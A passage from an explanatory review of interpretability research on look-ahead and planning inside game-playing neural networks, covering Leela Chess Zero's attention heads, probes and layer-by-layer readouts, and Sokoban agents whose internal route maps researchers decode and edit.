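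L12H12 can't be the whole mechanism, though. In most puzzles, cutting the link does much less damage, so the network either has other routes for this information or finds the move without it. In puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, the result reverses, and zeroing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than cutting the link, so the head may do something different there. The most precise causal result therefore applies mainly to sacrifices.

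A second group of heads appears to work in the other direction, from a future move to its consequences. Each head's attention pattern looks like the legal moves of one kind of piece. A knight head, for instance, connects squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by looking through examples. They also saw weaker signs of heads for other pieces but left them out, and they suspect that the network handles queens mostly by combining rook and bishop heads.

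A rook head could carry information about which squares a rook on h4 would attack. To test this, the team blocked the information flowing out of the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. In the example, they blocked information from h4 in every rook head. They left the connection from h4 to d4 intact so that the network would keep information about the rook move itself and lose only information about its consequences.

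The test used puzzles whose principal variation continues past the third move, so that there is something left to work out. The example ends in mate at move three, so it only illustrates the method. In 60% of the test puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces did little, and so did blocking a random square. This effect is much more common than the one from L12H12, but the intervention is also blunter because it sets many weights in many heads to zero at once. Piece-movement heads surely have simpler functions too, such as tracking what the pieces currently attack.

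### Reading the third move with a probe

The patching results show that the network needs something on h4, but they don't reveal what the information is. The team therefore trained a probe to name the third move's landing square. Its design copies the arithmetic that an attention head uses to set its weights. Write h(y) for the 768 activations at square y, and t₁ for the first move's landing square, which the team reads off Leela's output. The probe learns two matrices, U and V, each of which compresses 768 numbers into 32, and a constant c. It gives every square y a score:

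score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t₁)) + c

The dot means multiplying the two lists of 32 numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The probe then converts the scores into probabilities for the third move's landing square, t₃:

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = e^score(y) / Σ e^score(z), with the sum running over all 64 squares z

In the example, the probe is correct if h4 scores highest when paired with g6. A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, predicts the square the piece leaves.

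After layer 12, the probe correctly predicts the landing square in 92% of puzzles not used to train it. The same kind of probe gets 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, well above the 1.6% expected from random guessing, because even a random network passes on some information about where the pieces stand. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the test on a new set of solved puzzles and reached 90%.

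The probe's accuracy is so high partly because of the choice of puzzles. Leela solves all of them, the opponent's reply is nearly forced, and only one follow-up wins. In a normal middlegame, the third move depends on what the opponent does, and no probe could predict it this well.

The probe shows that the trained network encodes the third move, and the causal experiments show that the third move's square matters to Leela's choice of move. These findings very plausibly concern the same information, but no single experiment establishes that. Ideally, a researcher would erase exactly the information that the probe reads and see the first move change. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often spoils Leela's play, but that arbitrary changes to the activations can do as much harm. The team also had no result in which adding a direction made Leela switch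 to another line.

### Fifth and seventh moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the same kinds of test to longer lines. Cruz classifies puzzles by the squares the moves land on, numbering each new square in order of appearance. The knight puzzle is a 112 because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on a new square. In a 123, all three moves land on different squares.

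Which heads matter depends heavily on the puzzle type. L12H12 is important in 112 puzzles and much less so in the other three-move types. In 111 puzzles, where all three moves go to the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. No single head has a strong effect in 122 and 123 puzzles, so any look-ahead there is either spread over many heads or weak.

In five-move lines, the importance of the fifth move's landing square depends mostly on how the last three moves relate to one another:

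| Last three moves of the line | Example | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the solver then plays elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| The solver captures the piece that the opponent just moved | 11233 | Barely any |

(Recapturing is usually the obvious thing to do, which may be why its square matters so little.)

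Cruz found the same order for the third move in three-move puzzles, and roughly the same order for the seventh move in longer ones. L12H12 also follows this pattern. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth move's square directly to the first's, and also from the fifth to the third. This suggests that the network reuses what it learned about the relation between consecutive moves at different depths, which is closer to a procedure than to a separate rule for each depth. The pattern has exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, L12H12 mostly links the third move to the first, although the pattern predicts a link from the fifth. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, is also important in some five-move puzzles, especially those that don't end in mate.

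For the seventh move, Cruz had only about 2,200 puzzles, even after loosening the filters. Patching the seventh move's square has a small effect in most puzzle types. In the type examined most closely, where nearly every move lands on a new square, a probe predicts the seventh move only slightly better from Leela than from an untrained network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the network's limit. The paper's phrase "seven moves ahead" counts the move Leela is about to play, so the seventh move is six moves in the future.

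A mate in four also ends on the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, yet the newer Chessformer solves most such puzzles. Either Chessformer looks further ahead, or a network can find the start of many long combinations without representing their end.

### The opponent's missing reply

Neither study found much effect from patching the square where the opponent's reply lands. Cruz reports that a separate second or fourth move plays no significant direct role in any type of puzzle. This fits poorly with the idea that Leela does something like a chess engine's search, because half of an engine's search goes to replies.

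Jenner and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The replies in their puzzles are obvious, so the network may not need to compute them. Alternatively, the test may be unsuitable. If patching removed the pawn capture on g6 from the network's computation, the knight would appear safe there, and the knight move would look as good as before or better. The move's probability would then stay high even if the network normally computes the capture.

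Cruz's probes give some support to the view that Leela represents the opponent's replies. In 12345 puzzles, a probe reads both sides' moves with high accuracy, though the fourth move, which is the opponent's, is harder to read than the fifth, which is the solver's. Probing an untrained network also works fairly well for the second move, so the result for that move is weaker evidence than it seems. Neither study tested positions where a tempting move fails to one hidden reply, which a network that ignored the opponent would get wrong. The causal evidence so far therefore covers the solver's own future moves and provides little evidence on whether Leela checks them against the opponent's replies.

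### Calculation, or a pattern that spans several moves

The measurements so far could all be correct even if Leela doesn't calculate anything. Perhaps the network learned patterns in training that each span several moves, such as "a knight can be sacrificed on g6, the pawn has to take, and a rook can reach the open file". To recognise that pattern, the network has to check whether a rook can get to h4. The activations on h4 would then matter, and information would have to move from h4 to g6, as observed in the experiments.

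In an earlier study, from 2023, Haoxing Du examined how the network in Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, reads ladders. A ladder is a chase that zigzags across the board, with the attacker threatening to capture the defender's stones on every turn. The defender loses the stones if the chase reaches the edge, but escapes if another of the defender's stones already stands in the path. People usually read a ladder by mentally following the zigzag. On 50 pairs of boards, the network typically gave the move that continues the chase a probability of about 40% when the path was clear and 3% when a stone blocked it, so it could recognize the difference in these cases without search.

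Du traced most of the difference to one of the network's 256 channels, each a grid with one number for each point on the board. Copying this channel's values in the first five layers from the blocked board to the clear one produced 80% of the change in the network's judgement. The signal forms about as early as it can, since information crosses at most two points of the board per layer. But when Du moved one stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the channel's values were almost the same. The channel seems to respond to a stone in a certain diagonal direction, whether or not there is a ladder. The network judges the outcome of a long sequence correctly, but this finding gives no evidence that it represents the moves in that sequence.

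The evidence for Leela Chess Zero goes further than this. The square that matters is the one where a particular move lands, which changes from puzzle to puzzle, and a probe can identify it. The same heads handle many different squares, and L12H12 plays a similar role at different depths. A library of separate patterns could produce all this only if the patterns shared many components, and with enough sharing the library becomes hard to distinguish from a procedure.

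Cruz leaves tests on unfamiliar positions and altered rules to future work, and says the results can't show whether the network truly plans or matches sophisticated patterns. Look-ahead in the sense used here doesn't depend on the answer. If Leela recognises a pattern that includes a later rook move to a particular square, and picks a knight move now because of it, it represents a future move and uses it.

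How the network arrives at the rook move is still unknown. Jenner described two possibilities to Filan. The network might first identify an attractive mating move and then find a way to make it possible, or it might go through candidate moves and evaluate each one by its best follow-up. Only the second would be much like a search, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

### Two lines of play at once

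Every experiment so far follows a single line. Cruz also looked for two lines, in positions where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each first move had to lead to a reply and a follow-up that Leela rated at 70% or more, and one of the two lines had to be the correct solution. The lines also had to be three moves long, avoid checkmate and, between them, use four different squares for the solver's moves, so that their effects could be told apart. Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

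For each puzzle, Cruz altered the board in a way that spoiled both lines, A and B, then patched one square at a time. Patching the landing square of B's first move made Leela more likely to choose A, and vice versa. This is almost inevitable, since the network computes B's score at that square. Patching the landing square of B's third move also often made Leela more likely to play A's first move. This result is more interesting because a later move, in a line the network might not choose, affected its current choice.

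The effect is smaller than in the single-line experiments and varies between types of puzzle. The published plots cover four types, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, so each curve is based on little data. The effect is clearest in the types where L12H12 is strong. In these, the head seems to link the third move to the first within each line separately.

This establishes that Leela can represent two possible futures at once and that both affect its choice. It is less clear that the network compares them, because its move probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering one raises the others. Suppose it gives the first moves of lines A and B 45% each and all other moves 10%. If patching B's third move lowers only the score of B's first move, by 1, then A's first move rises to 63% with no change to its own score. Two separate pieces of look-ahead, each supporting its own first move, would therefore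 produce Cruz's result, and the only comparison would happen in the last step, when the network turns scores into probabilities.

Scoring candidate moves separately and taking the highest would count as search in a thin sense. A chess engine does the same, and the definition of internal search doesn't require the comparison to happen early. But an engine's scores reflect where each line ends up, and Cruz's experiment doesn't show what the third move contributes to the score. It may contribute an estimate of the resulting position, or just a signal that a familiar follow-up is available. The experiment also contains no line that Leela considered and rejected because of a reply, which is how search prevents blunders. The experiment extends the evidence from one line to two and makes some form of comparison likely, but it doesn't show that Leela weighs outcomes.

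An unpublished test that Jenner described to Filan bears more directly on whether Leela's computation is structured like a search. The team set up a few positions in which either of two first moves led to checkmate, and measured Leela's estimate of its winning chances. The estimate stayed high when they interfered with one of the moves, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the sum of the two separate effects. An engine that searches would show this pattern because it values a position by the best move available, so losing one of two winning moves doesn't change that value. But redundant parts inside a network can produce the same pattern without comparing lines of play, and the team never found a way to run the test on a large set of puzzles.

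Cruz also tried to study double mates, but the Lichess collection contained no suitable examples with two different first moves, so the test positions had to be made by hand. In these, L12H12 connected squares across the two lines as well as within them, which might be a sign that the network was comparing the lines. But even in fairly simple positions, Leela didn't always play either mate, whereas a search program that looked three moves ahead would have found both.

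## Positions where Leela finds the right move and plays another

When Leela misses a mate, as it did in some of Cruz's double-mate positions, it may have failed to look ahead, or it may have looked ahead and then chosen its move on other grounds. Telling these apart requires knowing which move the network favours partway through its computation. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025; revised in 2026 as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*) presents a way to read this from Leela's policy network after every layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer favours the winning move but the network outputs a different one.

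### Reading a move from every layer

The method adapts the logit lens, a technique that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. The logit lens takes the activations from a middle layer and feeds them straight into the network's last step, which turns activations into an output. This works well when layers only add to the residual stream, because activations from different layers then have roughly the same format. Leela also rescales the stream after each addition:

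new h = Norm(α × h + output of the attention heads or the MLP)

Norm shifts and scales the 768 numbers at each square to a standard mean and spread, then adjusts each with learned constants. The factor α is about 2.34. Activations that skipped the later rescalings would reach the last step in the wrong format. Sandmann and colleagues therefore run the whole network but zero the outputs of every attention head and MLP after the layer they want to read, so the later layers only rescale the activations. The readout is the move the network would choose if its remaining layers contributed nothing.

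The method has no trained parts. The tuned lens, a common alternative for language models, learns to translate each layer's activations to match the network's final output, which would tend to remove the disagreements the team was looking for. But a layer might contain the right move in a form that the last step can't use, so a bad readout from the untrained method doesn't prove that the information is missing.

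In the puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, for example, White gives up a knight on g6 to mate with a rook on h4. A rook move that attacks Black's queen ranks first in the readouts from layers 4 to 8 (the fifteen layers are numbered 0 to 14). The knight sacrifice takes the lead at layer 9 with only 15%, rises to 53% at layer 12, falls to 33% at layer 13 and finishes at 71%.

To measure how good the readouts are, the team had them play a tournament against each other, with 400 games per pairing:

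| Readout after layer | Input only | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 351 | 609 | 730 | 993 | 1030 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly at first, but gains only 124 points between layers 5 and 11. The last three layers add 1,151. The same jump appears after layer 11 when the readouts play as bots on Lichess. It begins at the layer containing L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the third move's square to the first's. This timing would be expected if the results of look-ahead start to affect the move scores there, but it is weak evidence on its own because the late layers do many other things.

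In Leela's first layers, a readout's ranking of the legal moves correlates negatively with the final ranking, and the correlation stays low until about layer 12. The network therefore doesn't simply grow more confident in an early guess. In GPT-2, the corresponding correlation rises almost steadily from layer to layer.

### Puzzles that the network solves and then forgets

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move is the favourite at some earlier layer but not in the output. In their main example, Black's queen can capture on f1 with check, forcing mate. Every other move loses. The readout gives the capture 88% at layer 12, 31% at layer 13 and 6% in the output, where a queen retreat to c8 is the favourite with 37%.

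The team collected such cases from the Lichess puzzles, using filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues. Leela could miss the first move, but it had to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% in the position where that move was due. This ensured that it could follow the winning line once someone else had started it. The filters produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles and, for comparison, 23,601 that the network solves.

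A puzzle can meet the definition without any look-ahead, because any of the fourteen layers before the last might favour the right move for a bad reason. In the example, the queen capture already leads with 46% after layer 0, before the network could have calculated much. The solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, so a layer with a crude preference for such moves would often favour the right one.

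Sandmann and colleagues repeated the original look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again matters far more than other squares. They count look-ahead as present if patching this square lowers the log odds of the correct move further than 95% of patches to random squares do. 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test meet this criterion. A probe predicts the third move's landing square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Part of this gap may come from the puzzles themselves, since probes on an untrained network also do worse on the forgotten ones.

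The attention link from the third move's square to the first's also works as it does in solved puzzles. Setting this weight in L12H12 to zero lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, about as often as Jenner and colleagues found in solved ones. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, removing this weight has a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the queen example, removing it cuts the probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead still raises the capture's probability, but not enough for the network to choose it.

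The team also tested whether look-ahead was the reason the right move was leading. In the 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead is present and the right move still leads at layer 13, they cut the link in L12H12. The right move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links instead. Also cutting the corresponding link in a second head, L13H3, raised the figure to 44.4%. These are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes, so look-ahead put the right move in front in a good share of the forgotten puzzles. In the rest, the right move may have been leading for a simpler reason. The paper's statement that the network "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it" is therefore better supported for some puzzles than for others.

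### A late preference for safe moves

In 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten solutions, the winning line involves a sacrifice, meaning that the solver's material balance falls below its starting value at some point. In 68.3% of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, and tested this with the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine whose programmers wrote separate formulas for things like king safety and threats. Later versions replaced these formulas with a neural network.

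For each term c, the team measured how much a layer's favoured moves tend to raise it:

preference for c = Σ P(m) × (c after move m − c before it), with the sum running over all legal moves

Suppose a layer assigns 80% probability to a move that adds 20 centipawns of king safety and 20% to a move that costs 30. Its preference for king safety is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10 centipawns. Across 10,000 positions from games between engines, the early and middle layers favour moves that make threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the preference shifts towards moves that protect the network's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

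This is only a correlation, so the team also steered the network. For each term and layer, they used ordinary game positions, not puzzles, to compute the direction in the activations that most increases the final preference for that term. They then added or subtracted this direction at all 64 squares. The best result came from reducing the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats at layer 13. This raised the share solved in a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set. Random directions helped much less.

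Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones. These figures imply that about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles are forgotten, or roughly 40% of the network's failures. If steering only let the network play solutions it had already found, it shouldn't help much where no layer had found one. Some of the benefit probably comes from a general shift toward attacking moves, which helps because so many puzzles reward sacrifices.

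Two further results support the team's explanation. First, terms that better distinguish captures, checks and sacrifices from other moves tend to steer better, but three of the four safety-related terms steer clearly better than this tendency predicts. Second, steering at layer 2 recovers many forgotten puzzles while hardly changing the readouts of the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds appears only in the last layer, which suggests steering mainly weakens a late correction.

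When Leela changes its move after layer 13, the change usually helps. Playing the last layer's choice is almost 600 Elo stronger than playing layer 13's.

### What the training procedure would have asked for

Leela's policy network learns to copy the results of a tree search, and that search prefers the correct move to the safe one in almost all the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on each puzzle with the original settings. On average, the search spent 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have been trained towards the solution.

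The team also compared the readouts with this target, using the loss from training (lower is better):

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at layer 13 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Loss at the output | 2.22 | 0.52 |

The contrast is partly a result of selection, because the first column includes only puzzles where the network's output is wrong. But it does show that the last layer moves the network away from its training target on these positions. Sandmann and colleagues explain this by suggesting that such positions were probably absent from the training games. Training minimises the average loss over many positions with one set of weights, so the network can learn a preference that is right for most positions and apply it to one where it is wrong.

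The complete engine usually corrects the mistake. With a limit of 8 positions per search, it finds the right first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles, and with a limit of 800, in 97.8%. Search can do this because Leela's value estimate rises sharply once the sacrifice has been played. The solver's estimated chance of winning averages 21.6% before the move and 75.6% after it. In the queen example, it rises from 1.4% to 99.8%. This also helps explain why Leela solves more puzzles when it picks moves by value, since it then evaluates the position after each move.

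If the network had calculated the winning line and evaluated the result, its value estimate should already have been high before the move. The low estimate therefore limits how much calculation we can attribute to it. The network has information about the later moves that favours the right first move, but neither its policy output nor its value output fully reflects a win.

### Mechanism and behaviour

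Leela's look-ahead mechanism was working at layer 12 and pointed to the queen capture on f1, but the network retreated to c8. Finding a planning mechanism therefore doesn't tell us how much its result will count against the network's other preferences. Someone who saw only the retreat would have wrongly concluded that the network had missed the mate. This mistake matters for anyone hoping to certify from a system's behaviour that it doesn't plan, because a bad move doesn't show that a planning mechanism is absent or inactive.

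It is less clear how often this happens in other networks. Forgotten puzzles also appear in four other Leela networks of different sizes, but Sandmann and colleagues ran the causal experiments on only one network. All the networks rescale their activations in the same unusual place, so the effect might depend partly on that design. The Stockfish terms are stand-ins for whatever Leela represents, and they evaluate a position only one move ahead. Nobody has traced which components produce the late preference for safety.

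Language models show a similar gap between what researchers can decode and what the model outputs. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), a probe could read the correct count from models that gave the wrong number. In the middle and late layers, it read the count more cleanly on inputs the models got wrong than on those they got right. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examines factual questions where the right answer can be decoded midway through the model, but the model outputs a different one. Strengthening support for the correct answer inside Llama-3.1-8B recovered the answer's first token in 84.6% of the failures, but the full answer in only 38.0%.

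## Plans in agents trained by trial and error on Sokoban

Leela's policy network learned from the results of a tree search, but agents trained on the puzzle game Sokoban had no search results to copy. They tried moves, and training adjusted their weights based on the rewards they earned for getting boxes onto targets. Any plans inside such an agent must therefore have come from trial and error, with some help from the network's design. Researchers have also traced these plans in much more detail than those in chess networks, down to particular weights.

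### A game of irreversible moves

A Sokoban player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. In the standard levels, the playable area is 8 by 8 squares, and a typical solution takes about thirty steps.

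In many levels, taking the nearest reward is a mistake. Suppose one target lies at the entrance to a corridor, with a box beside it, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a reward immediately but permanently blocks the corridor. The player should first push the near box out of the way, which makes sense only as preparation for moving the far box onto its target.

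The agents earn 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. They lose 1 for pushing a box off a target, and a small amount for every step. The network outputs a probability for each of the four directions, along with an estimate of the total reward still to come. After each action, training changes the weights in proportion to

(reward that followed − reward predicted) × ∇ log P(action)

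where P(action) is the probability the network gave to the action, and ∇ stands for the change in weights that raises its logarithm fastest. An action that turned out better than predicted becomes more likely. The formula contains no term for where the boxes will be later, so if the network represents their future positions, it does so because this helped it choose moves or predict rewards.

### The DRC network and its behaviour

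*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, the network that nearly all later work examines. Its usual version has three layers, each with a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board. These numbers form 32 maps of the board, called channels. A layer updates the numbers for a square by combining the current picture of the level, the output of another layer, and its own previous numbers for that square and its neighbours. It combines them using small grids of weights, called kernels, which are the same for every square.

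The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick. Its memory carries over from one move to the next, so a computation can continue while the agent walks. The network shares averages and maxima over the whole board, but detailed information mostly travels from a square to its neighbours.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour and looked for three signs of it. The first was success on unfamiliar puzzles. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of test levels, while a large convolutional network without memory (a ResNet) solved 96% and an agent with a built-in mechanism for simulating future states solved 84%. The DRC's performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, which was more than in training. The second sign was learning from little data. When the DRC was trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate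 was 6.5 points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller DRC with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points.

The third sign is that trained agents did better with more time to compute. When the team forced them to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, they received no new information, but their success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not arranged as a grid, did not improve.

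Extra computation could help for other reasons, though. A comment on *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post from the research group FAR AI about its copy of the DRC, suggested that the network might use the time to extract more complex features from the current position, as a deeper network without memory would. This is hard to rule out from behaviour alone.

### Reading and rewriting the route

Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC for two pieces of information about each square. One was whether the agent would step onto the square again, and if so, from which direction. The other was whether the agent would push a box off it, and if so, which way. Both have five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The answers depend on what the agent does in the rest of the level, so the team could label a position only after the level had ended.

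Each of their linear probes used only the 32 numbers at one square in one layer and had 160 weights. The probes still predicted both kinds of information far better than probes that used the picture of the level. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input hardly helped, so the network stores its information about a square's future at that square. When the team drew the probes' predictions on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, with some mistakes.

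The paths also improved with time. Over five forced waiting steps, or fifteen ticks, they became steadily better predictions of what the agent would later do. To see what the extra time was for, the team built levels with the blocked-corridor trap and varied the length of the corridor:

| Squares in the corridor | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting steps needed to solve at least half of the levels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

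Each waiting step let the decoded path cover about four more squares. In the longest corridors, the path grew backwards from the far end, and the agent's first move changed once the path reached the entrance. This is hard to explain as general feature extraction, because the time needed depends on how far the path has to extend.

Decoding a plan supports only the weakest claim, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They made 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without interference, the agent took the short route. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each answer, and adding the list for "never" to the activations at a square pushes the network towards representing that nothing will happen there. The team added this list along the short route, and the list for the appropriate direction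 at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random lists of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
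| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The result for boxes in the first layer is the weakest, because random changes sometimes worked too and their success rates varied a lot. The other results clearly reach the level of causal use. They are also partial evidence of fitted steps, since the team marked only the first square of the long route and the network computed the rest. In the examples the team illustrated, the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour.

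To find out when the plans appear, Bush and colleagues saved the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. At each point they measured how well probes could read the plans, and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved when given five steps to wait. The two measures were strongly correlated, and the agent benefited reliably from extra time only once the plans were well formed. This correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve together early in training.

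The evidence that the network evaluates its plans consisted mostly of examples. In some, the first path ran through a corridor where the agent couldn't get behind the box to push it, and a few ticks later the path took a longer way round. In others, two boxes were headed for the same target until one path switched to a free target. When the team added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the path changed to avoid it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the path changed in three of the five examples they showed. These cases look like evaluation, but they don't show what made the plans change.

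### Fifty steps ahead, and pacing for time

FAR AI trained its own DRC for two billion steps. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested it on the standard dataset's hard levels instead of specially built ones. A probe for box directions predicted over 90% of box moves fifty steps before they happened, excluding the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming.

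Their interventions were a harder test than those of Bush and colleagues, because they tried to change a box's direction at arbitrary moments in difficult levels, where most changes are bad moves. They succeeded 49.3% of the time. The network often did not follow directions that would immediately trap the box, so the team also measured how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked without immediately trapping it, which was 82.5%. For the agent's own steps, the two rates were 7.1% and 20.7%. The plan seems to consist mainly of box pushes, and the agent's walking follows from them. After the interventions stopped, the network usually stopped following the imposed route and found a better one.

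Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. They found 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of them beginning in the first five steps, and suspected that the cycles gave the agent more time to compute.

Several results support this. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the team replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed exactly the same path for at least thirty steps in at least 60% of levels. The decoded plan also improved about 60% faster during cycles than at comparable times outside them, although plans were worse when a cycle began and so had more room to improve.

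In the most convincing test, new agents could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking. As the penalty for waiting shrank, the agents waited more and walked in circles less, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. Some cycles are probably accidents, but this pattern suggests that most are not.

The network probably has no clear representation of pacing. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle scored 31% on a measure where always answering yes scores 13%. Training could have produced the habit without such a representation, by favouring harmless moves whenever no plan was ready.

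The agent doesn't always take the time it needs. In levels that it solved only when given six waiting steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early if it didn't get them. *Pacing Outside the Box* points out that this haste may be reasonable given the penalty for each step, since an agent can earn more reward by solving slightly fewer levels faster.

### How the network builds a route

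In the next study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by hand instead of using probes. They found that many channels directly represent the plan. For example, a "box down" channel is active on the squares from which a box will be pushed down. Twenty channels each store box pushes in one direction, ten store the agent's steps, and 29 combine several directions. The team calls these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, 16 mark objects on the board or pass on the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

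To test the labels, the team erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 random path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. Directly changing the box channels altered the agent's action in 86.3% of attempts, slightly more than the best result with probes.

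Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover ten to fifty steps ahead. This lets the network plan two pushes from the same square. If one box must be pushed right from a square and another must later be pushed down from it, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is done.

Since the channels have plain meanings, the kernels that connect them can be read as rules for building a plan. A simplified version of one of the paper's examples has a box in the top left corner of an open area and a target in the bottom right. The entries show which way a box on each square would be pushed:

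| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Box: down or right | right | down |
| Row 2 | down | | down |
| Row 3 | right | right | Target |

The network fills in this map starting from both the box and the target. Kernels that respond to the picture of the level make the first marks. They activate "down" and "right" at the box. They also activate "right" on the square to the left of the target and "down" on the square above it, because those pushes would move a box onto the target.

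Other kernels, called plan extension kernels, then lengthen each piece one square at a time. "Down" on the box's square activates "down" on the square below, where the box would be after the push. Pieces that start at the target extend backward in the same way. "Right" in row 3, column 2 activates "right" in row 3, column 1, since a box has to come from there. Separate, weaker kernels handle turns, so a path continues straight unless something stops it. Signals from the target and from obstacles such as walls stop paths from extending too far.

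The pieces now meet to form two complete routes of equal length on the map, but the box can leave its square in only one direction. In the short-term channels, different directions on the same square suppress each other, so a small advantage grows until only one direction remains. This network's weights give "down" a slight advantage, so the "right" signal on the box's square fades. The extension kernels pass the result along the routes, and the agent pushes the box down. In the real example, both routes were visible during the agent's first step, and the network had settled on a direction for the box by the end of the second.

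In a similar level, the team removed the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other. Both routes then stayed active.

Understanding the mechanism also let the team fix a weakness. The network had trained only on small boards, and on large ones its paths faded after ten to fifteen squares. In a set of zigzag levels, it failed every level larger than 15 by 15. When the team multiplied the kernels that update the network's memory by 1.2, the paths lasted longer and the network solved these levels up to 25 by 25 without further training. Larger multipliers could make its activations chaotic.

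### Dead ends and competing routes

When a path runs into a wall, the network can do what programmers call backtracking, with the same weights that it uses to extend a path. In a 20 by 20 level that Taufeeque and colleagues examined in detail, a path growing backwards from the target reached a junction and went straight on, because the kernels for going straight are stronger. It then turned a corner and hit a wall. The wall produced a strong negative value in the channel, and the kernels that had built the path carried this value back along it. The path weakened as far as the junction, the other branch became active there, and that branch eventually met the path growing from the box.

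The team checked this by forcing the negative value at the wall to be positive. The network then kept the dead end, and its plan went through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a planned push had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels have other uses, such as suppressing a rival direction.

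This experiment comes close to the test of comparison that is missing for Leela, because the network keeps a route when the reason for rejecting it is removed. Together with the experiment that removed the suppressing kernels, it puts the Sokoban agent on the fourth rung of the ladder. The network represents alternative routes, and its choice depends on how they compete.

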